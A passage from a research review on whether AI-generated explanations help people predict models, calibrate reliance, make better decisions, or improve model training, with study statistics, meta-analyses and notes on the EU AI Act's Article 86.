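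The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth wrote the follow-up questions in seven ways, with 100 predictions per phase for each, and the results varied much more between question types than between phases.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
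| Makes a word such as "all" or "some" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Changes a premise with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |

An improvement of two points means about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth describe the gain as modest but do not test whether it is significant. By ordinary standards, it would be significant only if participants had changed fewer than about 60 answers between the phases. Even that calculation treats the answers as independent, although the same 28 people gave all of them. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a benefit of several points, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

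Participants' confidence changed far more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence rose from 3.21, slightly above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident", but participants were still wrong more than a third of the time. If the explanations caused this change, they mostly made people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions more accurate.

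The order of the phases makes the cause uncertain. The explanations always came in the second phase, with questions that participants had already considered, and no group saw the questions again without explanations. Familiarity alone could have raised confidence. It could also have hidden a benefit from the explanations, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. The instructions may also have misled participants. They described the explanation as the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, but the example on the screen explained the answer to the original question. A participant who took the instructions literally would have had good reason to feel confident.

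Participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a participant used this to predict how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, participants had to guess. Some explanations distracted participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail did not determine the model's next answer.

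### Why model judges gained more than people

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, and explanations seemed to help the models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 31 points on average for GPT-3.5 and about 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 2 for people.

However, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no every time. In one condition, where GPT-4 had written both the reasoning and the follow-up questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%. But the share of questions it answered rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. About 13 of the 15 points therefore came from answering more often. If GPT-4.1 had guessed at random instead of declining, the gain would have been about 7 points.

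Some of the benefit may be real. Without explanations, the judges often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations made them less likely to assume this, especially when that answer was wrong. But the judges are still not good substitutes for people, who learn less from explanations. On the questions that participants had also answered, GPT-3.5's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1's about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

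*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns against the related mistake of expecting a model whose responses resemble people's on one task to resemble them on similar tasks, as another person would. Here there was little resemblance to begin with. The gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured with five model observers may be genuine, but they are not evidence that a human reader would gain as much.

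### What people have not yet been asked to predict

Few researchers have asked people to predict a language model's behaviour, and the 2026 experiment used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Explanations from the strongest current models may be better, or they may only be more persuasive, which would widen the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to see an explanation, an explanation for a different answer, or no explanation, and then ask them to predict how a current model responds to ordinary requests. To reliably detect a gain in accuracy from 61% to 66%, it would need roughly 1,500 independent answers in each group, and more if each participant gave several.

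The most recent work on varied forms of explanation is Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026), which studies highlighted words, prose explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Some of the highlights mark connections instead of single words, such as between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence. Sun distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness and its plausibility. However, to measure simulatability, Sun trains a model to act as the observer in place of a person.

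The people in the thesis's user study had a different task. They saw a model's verdict on a factual claim and used evidence and explanations to decide whether the verdict was correct. Someone can do this well by reading the evidence, without being able to predict the model. A user who has noticed that a model treats every official-looking website as reliable could also predict many of its verdicts without knowing which ones are correct.

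## Do explanations lead people to trust the right answers?

To rely on a model appropriately, people have to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers *over-reliance* and rejecting right ones *under-reliance*. To measure both, they mix right and wrong answers and count how often participants accept each kind. Let R be the share of right answers that people accept, W the share of wrong answers that they accept, and *a* the share of the model's answers that are right. People then decide correctly in this share of cases:

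*a* · R + (1 − *a*) · (1 − W)

An explanation that raises people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points leads to more correct decisions if the model is right more than half the time, and to fewer if the model is usually wrong.

### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented chatbot, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants saw some answers alone and others with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, a search engine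 built on language models. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

An explanation alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between these increases, and they conclude that explanations raise reliance on both kinds of answer. Participants' confidence, measured on a seven-point scale, also rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

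Kim and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, using only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more natural than the right one, which explains why participants who saw no explanation accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

Theta was also much less accurate than real chatbots. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same for a model that is right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly in 75% of cases with an explanation and 65% without one. Accepting every answer would make them correct in 95% of cases. The rates would probably change as people got used to a better model. Even so, an experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot show that explanations do more harm than good in ordinary use. It does suggest that, with explanations, people would catch slightly fewer of the errors a better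 model still makes.

The explanations in this experiment gave reasons to believe the answer and did not describe how the model had reached it. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached the answer.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% back to 77%, which undid most of that drop. By the formula above, sources alone lead to the most correct decisions only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate model, people make more correct decisions when they have both sources and an explanation, because they accept more of the right answers.

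Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click and 20% for those without links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the content of the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

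Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Invented or irrelevant links might therefore increase trust in wrong answers, but the experiment did not test this.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent give a share of about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the contradictions.

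### Longer explanations and visible reasoning

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found no such effect of length on agreement. Participants agreed with an AI in 88.7% of their final decisions when they saw none of its reasoning, 90.0% when they saw a brief version and 90.7% when they saw an extensive one. In a second phase, the researchers told participants that they had a crucial piece of information the AI lacked. Participants then agreed with the AI less often, as they should have, but seeing its reasoning still raised their agreement from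 77.3% to more than 81%. The increases are small in both phases, but the second is more worrying because participants had a good reason to overrule the AI.

### One-sided and two-sided arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers themselves. Their participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers to problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a basic payment. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

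- only the answer;
- the answer and R1's full *reasoning trace*, the text it had written before answering;
- the answer and a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, similar to what many companies show their users;
- the answer and a one-sided justification, in which another model argued that the answer was right;
- the answer and two-sided arguments, in which that model argued both for and against it.

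The paper's main measure is *false trust*, the share of the accepted answers that are wrong. Its complement is *precision*, the share of the accepted answers that are right. The paper also gives *recall*, which is R in the formula above. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine how often people accepted wrong answers:

W = R · (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so W is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The table shows the same calculation for every group.

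| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided arguments | 68% | 47% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. With one-sided justifications, people accepted more wrong answers, yet false trust fell because they also accepted enough additional right ones. Palod and colleagues also report other measures because, as they point out, people could minimise false trust by rejecting everything.

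According to the abstract, reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative, and only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results don't support these claims. People who saw traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers only about 2 points more often. Another table in the paper, with slightly different figures, shows no increase in acceptance of wrong answers. The trace group also made as many correct judgments as the group that saw two-sided arguments.

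The evidence for two-sided arguments is narrower. People who saw them accepted 47% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 53% for people who saw no explanation. Two-sided arguments also raised acceptance of right answers. Summaries had both effects too, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues say that only two-sided arguments did.

All these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The difference of 6 or 7 points between two-sided arguments and no explanation could easily be chance. The increases in accepted right answers with traces and one-sided justifications are just large enough to exceed the margin of error. That margin is probably too small, because the calculation treats the judgments as independent although each person made eight.

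The best explanation may depend on what the reader knows. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. People who thought they might solve the problem did best with two-sided arguments, judging correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% without an explanation. People who said they could not solve it did best with traces, at 58.9% compared with 46.7%. People who said they knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time without an explanation but 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments, which may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. These patterns need to be confirmed, because splitting about 200 judgments per group three ways leaves small samples.

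Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83% of the one-sided justifications helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the justifications afterwards. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not, but they judged less accurately when they found it helpful (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). Perhaps the raw traces contained signs of confusion that a polished justification would have hidden.

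### Explanations in conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they can ask for explanations in a conversation. In the study, at Delft University of Technology, 306 participants assessed ten loan applications with the help of a classifier that was right 70% of the time. For each application, participants first decided on their own, then saw the classifier's recommendation and could change their decision.

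The study compared five groups of about 61 people. One group saw no explanations. Another used a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two groups used a scripted chatbot that offered the same explanations, and for one of these groups it steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their own decision. The last group used a chatbot powered by GPT-4, which chose among the explanations and described them in its own words.

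| Explanations | Final decisions that matched the AI | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot that checked people's reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

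The second and third columns of figures cover only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's. Explanations made people more willing to abandon their own decision, whether it was right or wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.059). People who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept their own right answer only 11% of the time. They also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for the group without explanations. Even so, they were worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the classifier.

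A participant who always followed the AI in this experiment would have been right 70% of the time, more often than any group was on average, so following it more often was not unreasonable. But someone who always follows the AI cannot catch its mistakes, and catching them is presumably why a bank would want a person involved. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the percentages for keeping a right answer are uncertain. The results are also evidence about explanations of a loan classifier rather than of a language model, since GPT-4 only described the explanations.

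*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that language models write from SHAP scores. In an earlier study, such explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. In the new study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used such explanations to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not significantly improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks.

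In one task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time with no written explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 in the same order. Only the correct explanation raised confidence significantly compared with none, though the one for a different week narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.051). In another task, the researchers gave the forecasting model false data about past consumption. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one, perhaps because the explanations described the false data as if it made sense.

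The judges were models, so this is not direct evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect may be larger in people, but this has not been tested.

### A favourable result

Wang, Sun and colleagues reported a much larger benefit in *LLM4Trust* (2026). Twenty volunteers who were new to the subject saw networks of users who had rated how much they trusted one another, and predicted how much one user would trust another. They answered 12 such questions twice, once with a language model's reasoning and once without. Their accuracy was 29% higher with the reasoning, and their confidence was 25% higher.

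Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer, which is the most important difference from the other experiments. Participants had to follow the reasoning to reach their own answer, and they could check each step against the network in front of them. The reasoning may also have taught them a method, because the models had received rules, such as the rule that trust along a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Participants could have learned this method without having to decide whether to trust the model.

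The result does not show that people would reject the model's mistakes. The models were right about two thirds of the time on a larger set of questions from the same source, and the researchers do not separate the cases where the reasoning was wrong. Participants who always followed the reasoning could have improved on average while copying its errors. They also answered the same questions twice, so practice could explain some of the gain if the version with reasoning tended to come second. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only 20 people took part.

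### Remedies for over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can cause under-reliance if it makes people doubt all of a model's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people still rejected too much of a model's advice when it came with explanations. Under-reliance matters more when a model is more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject.

Compared with reasoning traces, two-sided arguments lowered people's acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, but they lowered acceptance of right answers by about as much. If half of the answers are wrong, two-sided arguments are better whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If 95% of the answers are right and the acceptance rates stay the same, accepting a wrong answer has to do more than about 19 times as much harm, which may be true for a drug dose but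 is very unlikely for a quiz question.

The evidence for giving people sources is stronger than the evidence for two-sided arguments, because Kim and colleagues tested sources on many more people. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also supports giving people sources. Participants checked an AI's answers using either the full reference text, passages found by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. People given the passages worked faster than those given the full text and did about as well. People given the explanations were also quick, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes. The over-reliance was worse for long answers. Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, cites similar evidence from 2024 that people make better decisions with outside references such as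 Wikipedia than with a model's explanations.

Researchers need to measure what people do with sources as well as how they feel about them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers before and after adding explanations. Naming the sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust also did not always match the quality of the answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

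Another remedy is for the model to state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of explanations to reflect the model's confidence. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method can work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, and this is accurate, a user learns that about 20 are wrong but not which ones. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which showing confidence scores made people's trust more accurate but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that some ways of expressing uncertainty help and others do not.

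Designers can also use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which these reduced over-reliance, but the results of their own loan experiment were less encouraging. Every participant had to decide before seeing the AI's decision, yet those given explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. A chatbot that compared participants' reasons with the classifier's did not do significantly better than the ordinary scripted chatbot. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which several interventions for language models reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate overall.

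## What the studies show when pooled, and what is known from real use

Experiments on reliance disagree partly because many are too small to detect a modest effect. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments into one average and gives more weight to the more precise results. Because experiments score people on different scales, researchers first convert each result to a *standardised mean difference*:

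SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose people who assess loan applications get 70% right without explanations and 71.5% with them, and the standard deviation is 15 points. The SMD is then 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

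### How much explanations add to an AI's advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, and Haag compared the share they got right. Haag included only studies that gave different kinds of help to different people, which avoids the practice effects that complicate several experiments described earlier.

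| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

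People clearly do better with AI and explanations than with no AI, but most of that benefit comes from the AI's advice. Explanations add a standardized mean difference (SMD) of only 0.09. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by about 96%, and a random person with explanations would do better than a random person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. For an SMD of 0.52, the overlap is about 80%, and the person with AI would do better 64% of the time.

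By ordinary statistical standards, a single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably. Kim and colleagues' experiment on chatbot answers had 308 participants in total.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated 17 studies at low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four at high risk. A common fault was failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups. Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The ratings were also lenient in one respect, because Haag did not mark down studies whose only fault was having no plan published in advance. The low-risk studies make a large average benefit very unlikely, though they do not prove that explanations have no effect.

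The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49), so the table is not good evidence that attributions work better than counterfactuals. It is even weaker evidence about anchors, because Haag grouped them with counterfactuals while acknowledging that the two are logical opposites. Haag describes one article on anchors alone, published by Alufaisan and colleagues in 2021. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, two of the tasks that the inventors of anchors had used. The AI's predictions made participants more accurate, but adding anchors did not significantly improve their decisions further.

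An average can also hide explanations that work well in some settings and badly in others. In one experiment that Haag describes, participants judged whether meals contained more than a set amount of fat, and seeing similar examples helped them notice the AI's errors. In another, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers. LIME scores changed how they weighed the facts about each borrower, which sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions. But such cases seem to be exceptions. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, the average stayed at about 0.10, and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%.

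Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output. The result therefore concerns only whether people make better decisions with the model's help, not whether explanations correct their expectations of the model.

### An earlier estimate

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier pooled nine articles on the same outcome, the accuracy of people's decisions. The estimated benefit of AI with explanations was 0.59 compared with no AI, and 0.07 compared with AI without explanations (interval −0.15 to 0.30). This analysis shares some articles with Haag's, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Haag's larger sample changed the second estimate very little but narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero.

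They also defined explained and unexplained advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a statement of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag's comparison group included some people who saw such a statement. Haag's analysis therefore sometimes measures what an explanation adds beyond a confidence score.

Schemmer and colleagues also estimated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect of another experiment would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Because the analysis covered so few articles, a developer adding explanations to a new system could not have ruled out either a sizeable loss or a sizeable gain.

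### People and AI against the better of the two

People can do better with an AI's help than alone and still do no better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance, such as accuracy or quality, of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, though this figure may be inflated because the researchers found signs that journals favoured such results. The combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

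When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three experiments by one team. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI again with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, helping people to recognise an AI's mistakes becomes harder as the AI overtakes them, which is when they might most want an explanation.

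Explanations did not significantly change the results. This finding is weaker evidence than Haag's because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and the tasks and participants may also have differed between them.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think explanations looked useless because participants had no chance to learn from them. They reanalysed the same experiments and recorded whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. With explanations but without this feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

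There is good reason to expect feedback to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights look sensible only when its answer is right. Its users could discover this pattern only if they sometimes learned which answers were right. But only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied feedback alone. Berger and colleagues accept that their finding is a correlation. Feedback is also often slow outside the laboratory. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

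### More trust with almost no gain in performance

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. The correlation is modest, but if half of the people saw explanations and half did not, it would correspond to an SMD of about 0.4, more than four times the gain in performance that Haag found. Explanations may not have caused all of this correlation, since people who already trust a system may also find it easier to understand.

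Trust can rise this much with little effect on performance because people who trust a model more accept more of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. If explanations raise acceptance of both by *x* percentage points, and the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the formula for correct decisions in the previous section gives a change of

(2*a* − 1) · *x*

If a model is right 70% of the time, accepting its answers five percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong, raises the share of correct decisions by only two points. With the standard deviation of 15 points assumed earlier, that is an SMD of 0.13, slightly more than Haag's average of 0.09. An average gain that small could therefore arise even if explanations did nothing to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

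### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of the pooled evidence comes from classifiers and tasks with fixed options. Haag included only decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. About 85% of the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis came from choices between fixed options. Their search for studies ended in June 2023, only months after chatbots became popular. The systems in Atf and Lewis's studies were mainly neural networks, decision trees and other models that do not generate text.

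Unlike a set of word scores, a chatbot's explanation can contain facts and arguments about the question itself. These may help a reader work out the answer without knowing anything about the model, or mislead the reader if they are false. The pooled figures for attributions and counterfactuals do not measure either effect.

Recent experiments with explanations written by language models have had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the largest benefit. On law-school admission questions, participants got 72.5% right with explanations and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so the participants with explanations must have corrected some of its mistakes.

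*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a gain of only two to four percentage points, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Explanations may have helped so much with law-school questions because readers can check the logic of a question against its text. The pooled average is a reasonable starting guess for a chatbot that recommends one of a few options, but a poor guide to open-ended uses such as drafting a contract or planning a treatment, where no single choice is right.

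### Outside the laboratory

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people actually use AI. Berger and colleagues report that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand. Someone who uses a chatbot at work for months can learn how it tends to behave, but may also stop reading its explanations.

Some studies have tested explanations outside the laboratory, though not with language models. Haag cites an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms, and work by Senoner and colleagues that used explainable AI to improve quality in semiconductor manufacturing. For language models, Madsen and colleagues reported in 2021 that researchers rarely tested explanations in the setting where people would use them.

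*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were correct. Explanations may therefore help a hospital decide whether to keep a system but do little to help a doctor decide about one patient.

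A company or hospital could measure the benefit of a chatbot's explanations in real use by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing how many of the chatbot's errors each half caught. It would also have to compare how many correct answers each half rejected and how much time they spent.

### The legal right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not explanations improve decisions. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, not ordinary conversations with a chatbot. The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, and include some used in hiring and lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant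 effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, with exceptions. Article 86 covers only systems in the postponed category, but it gives the affected person a right instead of setting a technical requirement for the system. It is therefore unclear from these dates alone whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

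*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. This aim differs from making the decision more accurate, and none of the meta-analyses measured whether explanations achieve it. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the right to explanation is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data-protection law already contains an equivalent right.

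Article 86 does not mention LIME, anchors or any other explanation method. A bank could explain that a model's score decided an application, and that income and existing debts were the main factors, without describing the model's computation. But if the bank took those factors from an unfaithful explanation, the applicant might spend months disputing a figure that had not affected the decision.

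## Using explanations to change the model: evidence on human reasons and human values

A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation to dispute the decision, but only a developer can change the model. The developer might train the model to rely on the words that people consider important, use explanations to find and repair a fault, or put worked explanations in the prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Usable XAI*, a survey of such uses, that turning explanations into concrete steps that improve a model "remains a difficult task". One reason is that someone has to spend time reading the explanations and deciding what is wrong.

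### Training on human rationales

Ordinary training shows a model only which answer is correct. Human rationales also show it which words justify the answer. The usual way to use them is to add a term to the *loss*, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_task + λ · Φ(*r*, *h*)

L_task measures how wrong the model's answers are. The list *r* contains the model's attribution score for each word, and *h* contains people's marks, 1 for an important word and 0 for any other. Φ measures how far apart the two lists are, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its answers more accurate and bring its scores closer to people's marks.

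Suppose people mark "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad", while the model's scores are 0.6 for "movie", 0.1 for "not", 0.3 for "bad" and 0 for the other words. If Φ is the average squared difference, the penalty is (0.6² + 0.9² + 0.7²) / 5 = 0.332. The penalty is zero only when the marked words score 1 and the others score 0. A looser version requires only that every marked word score at least as high as every unmarked one.

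In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 versions of this penalty, combining six definitions of Φ with three attribution methods. They trained the language model BigBird on either short film reviews or pairs of sentences, for which it had to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They then tested it on the same kind of data and on new kinds. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1, which combines precision and recall, for sentence pairs, both in per cent.

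| Test data | Ordinary training | Best of 18 | Worst of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (familiar) | 94.2 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 96.7 | 74.7 |
| Product reviews | 90.7 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 92.1 | 94.8 | 82.3 |
| Sentence pairs (familiar) | 76.2 | 79.1 | 69.1 |
| Sentence pairs from another dataset | 46.2 | 55.3 | 40.9 |

Many versions did significantly better than ordinary training on new data, but none did on familiar data. The best figures probably overstate the benefit because they are the highest of 18. The improvement on long film reviews is also no larger than the standard deviation of the ordinary model's accuracy across its three training runs, which was 6.8 points. Stronger evidence is that all six versions based on attention scores beat ordinary training on all four new datasets.

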